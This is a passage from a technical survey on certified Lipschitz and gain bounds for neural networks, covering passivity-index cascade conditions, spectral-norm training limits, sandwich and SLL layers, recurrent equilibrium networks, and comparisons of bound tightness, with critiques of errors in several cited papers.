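Suppose layer $k$ satisfies the condition with indices $\delta_k$ and $\nu_k$, and we want the same kind of inequality for the whole network with indices $\delta$ and $\nu$. By the S-procedure, with weight 1 on every layer, it is enough that

$$\Delta x^\top \Delta f - \delta\|\Delta f\|^2 - \nu\|\Delta x\|^2 - \sum_{k=1}^{l} \big( \Delta h_{k-1}^\top \Delta h_k - \delta_k\|\Delta h_k\|^2 - \nu_k\|\Delta h_{k-1}\|^2 \big) \ge 0$$

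for all vectors. Collecting the squares leaves $\nu_1 - \nu$ in front of $\|\Delta x\|^2$, $\delta_{k-1} + \nu_k$ in front of $\|\Delta h_{k-1}\|^2$ for $k = 2, \dots, l$, and $\delta_l - \delta$ in front of $\|\Delta f\|^2$. For three layers the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}
\nu_1 - \nu & -\tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\
-\tfrac12 & \delta_1 + \nu_2 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \\
0 & -\tfrac12 & \delta_2 + \nu_3 & -\tfrac12 \\
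\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 & \delta_3 - \delta
\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The middle entries show that a layer with a negative $\nu_k$ must follow a layer whose $\delta_{k-1}$ is large enough to compensate for it.

Aquino and colleagues print the negative of this matrix, except that their middle entries are $-\nu_k + \delta_{k-1}$ instead of $-\nu_k - \delta_{k-1}$. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because they take the result from Yu and Antsaklis (2010), *A Passivity Measure Of Systems In Cascade Based On Passivity Indices*, where both terms have a minus sign. With the printed matrix, a strictly limited layer would count against the layer after it. Yu and Antsaklis also assume that all signals have the same dimension, which isn't true of a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs.

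Fixing every weight at 1 can ruin the bound. Take the earlier pair $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(3x)$ and $f = \mathrm{relu}(2h_1)$, with gain 6. The sectors $[0, 3]$ and $[0, 2]$ correspond to $\delta_1 = 1/3$, $\delta_2 = 1/2$ and $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 0$. Eliminating $\Delta h_1$ from the matrix condition shows that $\delta$ can be at most $-1/4$, and a negative $\delta$ gives no gain bound at all. With weights 4 and $2/3$ on the two layers, the indices $\delta = 1/4$ and $\nu = -3$ work, since the difference is a perfect square:

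$$3\big(\Delta x - \tfrac23 \Delta h_1 + \tfrac16 \Delta f\big)^2 \ge 0 .$$

These indices give the sector $[-2, 6]$, which gives the exact gain. Yu and Antsaklis use adjustable weights in their results for cascades whose subsystems all have positive $\delta_k$ or all have positive $\nu_k$. However, they set the weights to 1 in the more general result that Aquino and colleagues adopted.

### The first norm limit

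Checking a layer LMI at every training step would be slow, so both training methods replace it with a limit on the spectral norm. The first came from Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. They let the designer pick indices for each layer and then keep

$$\|W_k\| \le \frac{1}{\delta_k^2} + \frac{2|\nu_k|}{\delta_k} .$$

The proof doesn't establish the sector condition, because it derives an upper bound on the supply rate and only requires that bound to be nonnegative. The supply rate can still be negative. For example, a layer whose weight matrix is zero satisfies every norm limit, but its output never changes, so it violates the sector condition when $\nu_k > 0$. All the indices $\nu_k$ that Rahnama and colleagues list for their trained networks are positive.

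The paper's example for choosing indices also fails the cascade condition. The first two diagonal entries of its matrix are 0.03 and 1.24, and the off-diagonal entry linking them is $-\tfrac12$. The leading $2 \times 2$ block has determinant $0.03 \cdot 1.24 - 0.25 \approx -0.21$, so the matrix isn't positive semidefinite, although the paper describes it as positive definite.

Their measurements show the consequence. For the whole network they derive the bound

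$$\|\Delta f\|^2 \le \Big(\frac{1}{\delta^2} + \frac{2\nu}{\delta}\Big)\|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

With $\delta = 0.89$ and $\nu = 0.28$, a perturbation of length 0.1 should move the output by at most 0.138. On a three-layer digit classifier, the average change under attack was 0.244. Rahnama and colleagues report a bound of 0.435 and conclude that the network satisfies it, but they multiplied by $0.1$ where the formula has $0.1^2$. Evaluated correctly, the bound fails in all nine cases they tabulate.

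The training made the network less sensitive. Without it, the same attack moved the output by 1.233 on average, about five times as far. The three norm limits for this network were 1.83 each, so if training respected them, their product, $1.83^3 \approx 6.13$, is a valid bound on the gain. The measured ratio of 2.44 is well below this bound.

### The 2022 condition

Aquino and colleagues' norm limit has a sounder proof. For relu, take the layer LMI with every neuron's multiplier equal to $\lambda/2$:

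$$\begin{pmatrix} -\nu I & \tfrac12 I - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} W^\top \\ \tfrac12 I - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} W & (\lambda - \delta) I \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

It holds if neither diagonal block is smaller than the norm of the off-diagonal block, which is at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|$. Choosing $\lambda = \delta - \nu$ makes both diagonal blocks equal to $-\nu I$, and the requirement becomes

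$$\|W\| \le \frac{-2\nu - 1}{\delta - \nu} .$$

For general slope limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $m = (\alpha+\beta)/2$, $p = \alpha\beta$ and $\sigma$ the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, their condition is

$$\|W\| \le \frac{1}{|m|}\left( 1 - \frac{(\delta + \tfrac12)(1 - |p|\,\sigma^2)}{\delta - \nu} \right), \qquad |p|\,\sigma^2 \le 1 .$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\nu = -2$, the relu condition allows spectral norms up to 1 and certifies the sector $[-1, 2]$, which bounds the gain by 2. But a relu layer with spectral norm 1 has gain at most 1, so the certified bound is twice the one the spectral norm already gives. The limit on the norm also stays below 2 however wide the sector is, and is 1.94 for the sector $[-10, 20]$.

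Replacing $\tfrac12 I - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}W$ with a bound on its norm loses the information about the sign of $W$. A sector distinguishes $W$ from $-W$, since the output of one may point along the input while the output of the other points against it, but both matrices have the same norm. No test based on norms alone can do much better. Rotating the outputs of $W$ leaves its singular values unchanged, so if a layer passes such a test, every rotated version also passes and must satisfy the sector condition. One such rotation sends the most-stretched input direction to its exact opposite. With biases that keep all neurons on, the rotated layer has slope $-\|W\|$ in that direction, so $\|W\|$ can't exceed $|t_-|$, the size of the lower slope.

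The same reasoning applies to the cascade. Each layer's sector contains both $|t_-|$ and $-|t_-|$, so the cascade condition must also cover a chain of layers that multiply by these numbers, with an odd number of minus signs. That chain's slope is minus the product of all the $|t_-|$, and it must lie in the network's sector. For any relu network that passes both tests, the product bound is therefore at most the absolute value of the network's lower slope, which is smaller than the upper slope that the sector certifies as the gain, so the product bound implies the sector.

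If the indices are equal in all layers, the middle entries of the cascade matrix require $\delta_k \ge -\nu_k$, which lowers the relu limit to at most $1 - 1/(2|\nu_k|)$. Every weight matrix must then have norm below 1, so multiplying the norms already proves a gain below 1.

Aquino and colleagues suggest that leaky relu makes the condition easier to meet because its $p$ is positive. That can be true for square weight matrices, but $p$ has no effect in a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because $\sigma = 0$. With slopes 0.1 and 1, the limit for such a layer is the relu limit divided by 1.1. They are right that a positive $\nu$ is too strict. For relu, no matrix, not even zero, meets the condition when $\nu$ exceeds $-\tfrac12$.

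### Accuracy under attack

Both groups tested their networks mainly with two standard attacks. The fast gradient method changes the image in one step, in the direction that raises the classification loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back to within the allowed distance $\varepsilon$.

Rahnama and colleagues measured $\varepsilon$ as a Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The table shows the accuracy of their AlexNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. The last row is for the network with indices $\delta = 0.89$ and $\nu = 0.28$.

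| Training | Product of norm limits | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| L2 regularisation | – | – | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| Every norm at most 1 | 1 | 44% | 43.7% | 41.9% |
| Every norm at most 1.6 | 10.5 | 68% | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| Every norm at most 2 | 32 | 74% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Separate limit for each layer | 22 | 74% | 72.2% | 52.3% |

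Limiting the norms clearly helps against the stronger attack. Choosing a separate limit for each layer adds only 2.3 percentage points over a uniform limit of 2 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of all weights, is a weak comparison because even the smallest penalty tested left accuracy at 41% under the mildest attack.

Norm limits also improved the results of adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the best network trained with both methods reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for adversarial training alone. The benefit was smaller for ResNet50 on ImageNet, a much larger network. Under fast gradient method attacks, its accuracy rose from 57% to 61% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and from 34% to 38% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

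Aquino and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits and an AlexNet with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. Both networks used leaky ReLU with slopes 0.1 and 1 in every layer but the last. They set the indices for the whole network to $\delta = 0.4$ and $\nu = -2$ because these values gave the best results on MNIST. They then derived indices for each layer from the cascade condition and trained for 200 epochs. At attack strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, the norm-limited networks were more accurate than both plain and L2-regularised ones, and their advantage was largest under strong attacks. They report no certified accuracy for these results.

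The intended sector is unclear. The paper gives its slopes as about $-0.215$ and 0.465, but the paper's own formula gives $-1.31$ and 3.81 for the stated indices. The printed slopes would follow from $\delta = 4$ and $\nu = -0.4$. The choice of sector changes the gain bound, and any certified radius based on it, by a factor of about 8.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation. The share of images certified as safe is a lower bound, since some safe images may fail certification. With a gain bound of 3.81, certifying an image against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1 requires a gap of more than 0.54 between the top two scores. If 0.1 is instead the change allowed in every pixel, as in the usual form of the fast gradient sign method,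 the Euclidean length on an MNIST image can be 2.8 and the gap has to exceed 15. Aquino and colleagues don't specify the norm, so the attack strength could mean either.

The norm-limited networks could still have had valid certificates. For Rahnama and colleagues' digit classifier with three limits of 1.83, the product bound certifies robustness to perturbations of length 0.3 for every correctly classified image whose score gap exceeds 2.6. The certificates require accurate norms of the final weights. Power iteration, which both groups use to compute norms during training, approaches the spectral norm from below, so it can underestimate the norm.

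*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) separates training from proof for networks that control a physical system. It defines dissipativity only on bounded sets of states and disturbances, so that the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN can check the trained controller. The guarantee comes from this check, so it doesn't depend on whether the training method enforced dissipativity.

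## Networks that satisfy the gain condition by construction

Limiting spectral norms during training takes little time per step, but it proves nothing beyond the product bound. To train against the tighter LipSDP bound, one fixes the gain $\gamma$ in advance and treats the weights as unknowns alongside the multipliers. The last block of the LipSDP matrix contains $W_l^\top W_l$, which is quadratic in the weights. Dividing the matrix by $\gamma$, absorbing that factor into the multipliers and applying the Schur complement removes the square:

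$$H = \begin{pmatrix}
\gamma I & -W_1^\top \Lambda_1 & & & \\
-\Lambda_1 W_1 & 2\Lambda_1 & \ddots & & \\
 & \ddots & \ddots & -W_{l-1}^\top\Lambda_{l-1} & \\
 & & -\Lambda_{l-1}W_{l-1} & 2\Lambda_{l-1} & -W_l^\top \\
 & & & -W_l & \gamma I
\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The products $\Lambda_k W_k$ remain, and they make the problem nonconvex. For a single neuron, $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$ with $\gamma = 1$, the condition reduces to

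$$\lambda^2 w_1^2 + w_2^2 \le 2\lambda .$$

Some $\lambda$ satisfies this exactly when $|w_1 w_2| \le 1$. This region is not convex: the weights $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ are both in it, but their average, $(5.05, 5.05)$, gives a gain of 25.5. For any fixed $\lambda$, the allowed weights fill an ellipse, which is convex but covers only part of the region. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the ellipse contains $(10, 0.1)$ but excludes $(0.1, 10)$, although the two networks compute the same function.

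### Training with the matrix condition as a constraint

In their 2020 paper, Pauli and colleagues first train a network in the ordinary way, run LipSDP on it, and keep the resulting multipliers fixed, which makes the condition an LMI in the weights. They combine this LMI with gradient descent using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient steps lower the loss on one copy while pulling it towards the other. An SDP then updates the other copy so that it satisfies the LMI, and a third step adjusts the term that pulls the copies together. The method can either penalise the gain bound or enforce a chosen one. An enforced bound holds throughout training, but only for the copy updated by the SDP.

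They tested the penalty version on MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons:

| Training | Accuracy | Gain bound | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 |
| L2 regularisation | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 |
| LMI with fixed multipliers | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 |

The bound fell by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, but training took 45 times as long. An SDP that only checks this network has 51 unknowns, but the SDP in the training loop has one for every weight, about 10,300 in total.

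*Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022) replaces ADMM with a logarithmic barrier, a term in the loss that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the allowed set. Besides digit classifiers, the paper trains discriminators with a guaranteed gain of 1 for generative adversarial networks. The computation needed for the barrier still grows quickly with the size of the matrix.

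In 2025, ul Abdeen and colleagues introduced Lip-Loop, which optimizes the multipliers along with the weights instead of fixing them. It splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder with slopes between $-1$ and $1$, and absorbs the linear part into the weights. The condition then becomes an LMI in both the transformed weights and the inverse multipliers. On MNIST, Lip-Loop reached 97.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 9.8, compared with 96.3% and 13.2 for the 2020 method and 97.2% and 16.9 for the barrier method. The relation between the transformed and original weights is still nonlinear, and ADMM enforces it only up to a tolerance, so a rigorous bound requires running LipSDP on the final weights.

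Lip-Loop's SDP is too large for deep networks, so ul Abdeen and colleagues also propose a scalable method called RS-LMI. It targets the product bound because it relies on their mistaken claim that LipSDP splits into independent problems for each layer. To reduce computation, it multiplies each $W_k$ by a fixed random matrix $\Omega_k$ with few columns and penalises the size of $W_k\Omega_k$. They state that this controls $\|W_k\|$ with high probability. Such guarantees apply to weights chosen independently of $\Omega_k$, but here the weights are trained using the same $\Omega_k$. The penalty has no effect on input directions perpendicular to the columns of $\Omega_k$, so $W_k$ can still have a large singular value in those directions. The reported bounds are reliable only if someone recomputes the spectral norms of the final weights.

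Training a ResNet18 for ImageNet with RS-LMI took 1,533 seconds and 5.4 GB of memory, compared with 29,648 seconds and 117 GB with LipDiff. The network reached 63% accuracy, but its reported Lipschitz bound was 65,464. With that bound, a score gap of 10 would certify a radius of only about 0.0001.

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, return to small networks and address the other source of nonconvexity, the training loss. They start from a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output, and fix its multipliers, its output weights, and which neurons are on for each training example. Each neuron's output on each example is then linear in its incoming weights, so the squared error is convex and a solver can find the best incoming weights exactly. The algorithm alternates between this step and a LipSDP run that updates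 the multipliers. Neither step can raise the training objective, so the final network does at least as well on it as the starting network.

The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy on new data. Regression tests of networks with 100 hidden neurons compared median errors on clean and attacked inputs. For eight combinations of dataset and starting method, the networks built to satisfy the gain condition were the only ones with the lowest error at every attack strength.

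### The sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, remove the constraint by writing the weights as functions of free parameters, using functions that give $H \succeq 0$ for every parameter value. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network.

The starting point is that any matrix of the form $PP^\top$ is positive semidefinite. To reproduce the zeros in $H$, let $P$ have blocks $D_0, \dots, D_l$ on its diagonal, $-V_1, \dots, -V_l$ directly below it, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out $PP^\top$ and comparing it with $H$ gives, for the hidden layers,

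$$V_k V_k^\top + D_k D_k^\top = 2\Lambda_k, \qquad V_k D_{k-1}^\top = \Lambda_k W_k .$$

At the ends, $D_0 = \sqrt{\gamma}\, I$, $V_l V_l^\top + D_l D_l^\top = \gamma I$ and $V_l D_{l-1}^\top = W_l$.

The right-hand side $2\Lambda_k$ has to be diagonal, which an arbitrary choice of $V_k$ and $D_k$ would not achieve. Write $\Lambda_k = \Psi_k^2$ with a positive diagonal matrix $\Psi_k$, and set $D_k = \sqrt2\,\Psi_k A_k$ and $V_k = \sqrt2\,\Psi_k B_k$. The requirement becomes

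$$A_k A_k^\top + B_k B_k^\top = I .$$

For the output layer, $D_l = \sqrt\gamma A_l$ and $V_l = \sqrt\gamma B_l$ lead to the same requirement.

The Cayley transform produces such pairs from unconstrained matrices. Take any square matrix $G_k$ and any matrix $Y_k$ with as many columns as layer $k$ has neurons and as many rows as the layer has inputs. Let $Z = G_k - G_k^\top + Y_k^\top Y_k$ and

$$A_k^\top = (I + Z)^{-1}(I - Z), \qquad B_k^\top = -2Y_k(I + Z)^{-1} .$$

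The inverse always exists, because the symmetric part of $I + Z$ is $I + Y_k^\top Y_k$, which is positive definite. Since $Z + Z^\top = 2Y_k^\top Y_k$,

$$(I - Z)^\top(I - Z) + 4Y_k^\top Y_k = (I + Z)^\top(I + Z) ,$$

and multiplying by the inverses on both sides gives $A_kA_k^\top + B_kB_k^\top = I$.

Solving the equations for the weights completes the construction:

$$W_1 = \sqrt{2\gamma}\,\Psi_1^{-1}B_1, \qquad W_k = 2\Psi_k^{-1}B_k A_{k-1}^\top \Psi_{k-1}, \qquad W_l = \sqrt{2\gamma}\,B_l A_{l-1}^\top\Psi_{l-1} .$$

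The free parameters are $G_k$, $Y_k$, the logarithms of the entries of $\Psi_k$, and the biases. For a single neuron with $\gamma = 1$, the formulas give $w_1w_2 = 2ab_1b_2$, where $a^2 + b_1^2 = 1$ and $|b_2| \le 1$. Since $2|ab_1| \le a^2 + b_1^2 = 1$, the product lies between $-1$ and $1$ and can take any value in that range.

The small network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, $\Psi_1 = I$, $G_1 = 0$, $G_2 = 0$, $Y_1 = -(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $Y_2 = -(1, -1)^\top/\sqrt2$. These give

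$$B_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the weight formulas return $W_1 = (1,1)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1,-1)$. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, which a method that limits every norm to 1 would forbid.

Wang and Manchester prove that a network satisfies $H \succeq 0$ with positive multipliers exactly when its weights have this form. Running the steps backwards shows why. A positive semidefinite matrix with the block pattern of $H$ has a block Cholesky factor with the pattern of $P$. The multipliers determine $\Psi_k$, and dividing by it yields $A_k$ and $B_k$. The Cayley transform can produce this pair if $I + A_k$ is invertible. If it is not, replacing $D_k$ with $D_kU$ and $V_{k+1}$ with $V_{k+1}U$ for an orthogonal matrix $U$ leaves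 $PP^\top$ unchanged, and a suitable $U$ makes $A_k$ positive semidefinite, so that $I + A_k$ is invertible.

The same network also splits into separate layers. With $g_0 = \sqrt\gamma\,x$ and $g_k = \sqrt2 A_k^\top\Psi_k h_k$, it becomes

$$g_k = \sqrt2 A_k^\top\Psi_k\,\phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_k\, g_{k-1} + b_k\big), \qquad f(x) = \sqrt\gamma\, B_l\, g_{l-1} + b_l .$$

The activation function now sits between two matrices, hence the name "sandwich layer". Each layer has gain at most 1. Let $p = \Psi_k\Delta h_k$. The activation constraint gives $\|p\|^2 \le \sqrt2\,p^\top B_k\Delta g_{k-1}$, and therefore

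$$\|\Delta g_k\|^2 = 2\|p\|^2 - 2\|B_k^\top p\|^2 \le 2\sqrt2\,(B_k^\top p)^\top\Delta g_{k-1} - 2\|B_k^\top p\|^2 \le \|\Delta g_{k-1}\|^2 .$$

The last step holds because the difference between its two sides is $\|\sqrt2 B_k^\top p - \Delta g_{k-1}\|^2$. The squared length of $\Delta h_k$ in the layer metric is $\|\Delta g_k\|^2$, so the sandwich layers build the chain of metrics into the network.

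Each training step requires one matrix inverse per layer. After training, one can compute the weights $W_k$ once and use the network like any other.

### Residual layers in closed form

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid matrix inverses by solving a smaller condition by hand. Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) is a residual layer,

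$$y = x - 2WT^{-1}\phi(W^\top x + b) ,$$

where $W$ is free and $T$ is any positive diagonal matrix with $T \succeq W^\top W$. Its gain is at most 1. With $w$ for the increment of the activation and $v = W^\top\Delta x$, expanding the square and using $W^\top W \preceq T$ gives

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \|\Delta x\|^2 - 4\,w^\top T^{-1}(v - w) \le \|\Delta x\|^2 ,$$

since the activation constraint with multiplier $T^{-1}$ makes the subtracted term nonnegative. In one dimension with $W = T = 1$ and $b = 0$, the relu layer is $x - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) = -|x|$. It folds the line without shrinking any small step, so stacking such layers need not weaken the signal.

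Different formulas for $T$ recover older designs. With $T = \|W\|^2 I$ the layer is the convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and co-authors. SLL takes its formula from Gershgorin's theorem,

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j |(W^\top W)_{ij}|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i} ,$$

with trainable positive numbers $q_i$. The same condition also covers linear layers, because $WT^{-1/2}$ has spectral norm at most 1. This includes dividing a matrix by its norm, and the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), which uses the Gershgorin formula with every $q_i = 1$.

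Wang and Manchester compared several of these designs by fitting a square wave, whose jumps push any network towards the steepest slope its bound allows. The table gives the largest slope they found for each network as a percentage of the certified bound.

| Certified bound | AOL | Orthogonal weights | SLL | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 72.8 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
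| 10 | 47.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 94.0 |

In the sandwich network with a certified gain of 1, the product of the spectral norms was 65.9. The network used large weights that partly cancelled each other, which the other linear designs in the table do not allow.

The evidence from image classification is less settled. Araujo and colleagues reported that SLL had higher certified accuracy (the share of test images both classified correctly and certified at a given radius) than earlier designs. In October 2023 they added an erratum because an implementation error had made the original figures inaccurate. Wang and Manchester reported higher certified accuracy for sandwich layers than for previous approaches, but their paper appeared before the erratum, so the comparison with SLL needs checking against the corrected results.

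### Convolution kernels and networks with memory

For convolutions, Wang and Manchester apply the Cayley transform in the Fourier domain, where a convolution that wraps around the image edges becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency. A 32-by-32 image requires 544 complex matrix inverses per layer. The inverses also turn a small kernel into one that generally covers the whole image. On a 14-by-14 image, the kernel then has 196 positions instead of the 9 in a 3-by-3 kernel, so applying it directly takes about 22 times as many multiplications. Applying it in the Fourier domain avoids this increase but adds transforms before and after each activation.

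In *LipKernel*, Pauli and colleagues parameterise the kernel entries directly. They use the two-dimensional state-space form of a convolution, again with a Cayley transform, and construct a storage matrix explicitly so that every choice of free parameters satisfies the layer's dissipativity LMI. The resulting kernel has the chosen size, and standard software can apply it without extra work. They report evaluation times orders of magnitude shorter than for Fourier-domain layers, which matters for cameras and controllers that must respond in real time. LipKernel also allows zero padding, strides, dilated kernels (whose entries are spaced apart) and both common types of pooling.

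Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extend the approach to networks with memory. With state $z_t$ and input $x_t$, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) computes

$$w_t = \phi(D_{11}w_t + C_1z_t + D_{12}x_t + b_v), \qquad z_{t+1} = Az_t + B_1w_t + B_2x_t + b_z ,$$

and its output is a linear function of $z_t$, $w_t$ and $x_t$ plus a bias. The vector $w_t$ appears on both sides of the first equation, so the network has to solve for it at every step. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the stability LMI already guarantees a unique solution, because one of its diagonal blocks requires

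$$2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda \succ 0 .$$

Two solutions for the same state and input would differ by some $\Delta w$ with $\Delta v = D_{11}\Delta w$. The activation constraint then gives $2\Delta w^\top\Lambda(D_{11}\Delta w - \Delta w) \ge 0$, which contradicts the LMI unless $\Delta w = 0$.

Every REN is contracting, meaning that the effect of its starting state dies out. A designer can also prescribe other incremental constraints, such as a gain bound or incremental passivity. RENs include deep feedforward networks and all stable linear systems as special cases. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) distinguishes two parameterisations for training RENs. In the convex one, the weights, multipliers and stability certificate satisfy a joint LMI, while the direct one uses free parameters.

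Built-in bounds can also make later verification easier. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose decrease proves stability. Their networks can use normalised, orthogonal or sandwich layers. The known gain gives bounds on second and third derivatives, which speed up the search that checks the decrease condition. In exchange, the networks lose some expressivity.

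### Whether a tighter bound helps training

Kuang and colleagues found in 2026 tests that methods based on the product bound can do better than sandwich layers in practice. This is unexpected given the completeness of sandwich layers, since every relu network that meets the product bound also meets LipSDP.

Their method adds a multiple $\mu$ of the product bound to the loss. At regular intervals it multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so the penalty grows while the bound is too large. They also replace relu with a pair of functions, $v \mapsto (\cos v, \sin v)$. Their squared slopes add up to 1, so this activation never shrinks a small change. It also makes biases unnecessary because a shifted sine is a weighted sum of $\cos v$ and $\sin v$. The phase information that LipSDP ignores therefore moves into the weights.

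They trained MNIST classifiers with layers of 100 neurons at ten target bounds. The table shows the training loss for five of these bounds, with the lowest value in each row in bold.

| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | SLL | Product bound, relu | Product bound, cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $\mathbf{3.1 \times 10^{-4}}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
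| 16.7 | $4.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $\mathbf{3.2 \times 10^{-5}}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 27.8 | $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $\mathbf{1.7 \times 10^{-6}}$ |
| 59.9 | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\mathbf{3.2 \times 10^{-8}}$ |
| 100 | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $\mathbf{8.4 \times 10^{-9}}$ |

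CPL had the lowest loss at the three smallest targets, and the cosine and sine network had the lowest at the other seven. The relu column is the fairest test of the bound, because the sandwich network also uses relu. At a target of 10, the relu network with the product bound had 7.5 times the sandwich network's loss, but from about 60 upwards its loss was slightly lower. A tighter bound therefore helped only when the constraint was severe.

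These losses exaggerate the practical differences. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, and the paper gives no certified accuracy. A very small cross-entropy loss is roughly $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the gap between the top two scores. At a target of 100, the losses therefore correspond to gaps of about 17.7 for the sandwich network and 18.6 for the cosine and sine network, a difference of 5%. At a target of 10, the gaps are about 7.7 for the sandwich network and 5.7 for the relu network with the product bound. Dividing the gap by $\sqrt2$ times the target gives the certified radius, which for the sandwich network is about 0.55 at a target of 10 and 0.13 at 100. By this estimate, the tighter bound has its advantage at low targets, where the certified radii are largest.

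In a second experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image to $d$ numbers and reconstruct it, with a gain of at most 1 in a learned norm. The cosine and sine network's error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. No other network did noticeably better than PCA, and the sandwich network did worse, with an error of 7.77 against PCA's 4.29 at $d = 128$. Yet a sandwich network can reproduce PCA on these images, because large biases can keep every ReLU active and PCA's matrices have spectral norm 1. The constraint therefore allowed a better network than the one training found, so the shortfall came from the optimisation.

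LipSDP's advantage in analysing a finished network thus only partly carries over to training. During training the weights adapt to whichever bound the designer imposes, and training under the product bound can produce layers for which that bound is nearly tight. The activation function and the ease of optimisation then matter as much as the bound. Layers with a built-in bound still have the practical advantage of meeting the target exactly at every step, whereas one of Kuang and colleagues' final networks exceeded its target by 0.23%.

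## How loose the bounds are and what they certify

A gain bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant for three reasons. The activation constraint allows slope combinations that never occur, the method may restrict the layer metrics, and it may fix the multipliers one layer at a time. Even an exact bound has to cover the steepest region of input space, so it gives a weak certificate for an image in a much flatter region.

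### Measuring each loss

To measure what a restriction costs, one computes the bound with and without it on the same network. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* contains the data for such a comparison: 20 random relu networks with five inputs, two outputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer. These are the results for 20 layers of 40 neurons:

| Method | Inputs covered | Gain bound | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
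| Product bound | all | 5,187 | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | all | 50.8 | 0.03 |
| LipSDP-Layer | all | 10.9 | 32 |
| ECLipsE | all | 10.6 | 23 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | all | 3.19 | 51 |
| Local version of ECLipsE | a ball of radius 1 | 0.17 | 32 |

Restricting every metric to a multiple of the identity, which gives the product bound, loosens the bound by a factor of about 1,600 here. Sharing one multiplier per layer loosens it by a factor of 3.4, and choosing multipliers greedily loosens it by a factor of 3.3.

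Across the 20 networks, ECLipsE's greedy method gave bounds between 1.2 and 9.1 times LipSDP-Neuron's, a much larger gap than the 1% that Xu and Sivaranjani measured in 2024. The ratio grew with depth. In the comparable 2024 example, with 20 layers of 80 neurons, even the product bound was only about 30% above LipSDP's, so a greedy method could loosen the bound only a little.

The activation relaxation is easiest to isolate in a network with one hidden layer, where it is the only source of looseness in LipSDP's global bound. In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025), Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues compared LipSDP with LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, on small classifiers that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. They also sampled gradients at up to 150,000 inputs.

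| Hidden layers | Exact | LipSDP | LipSDP's excess | Best sampled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.1 | 100.8 | 31% | 77.1 |
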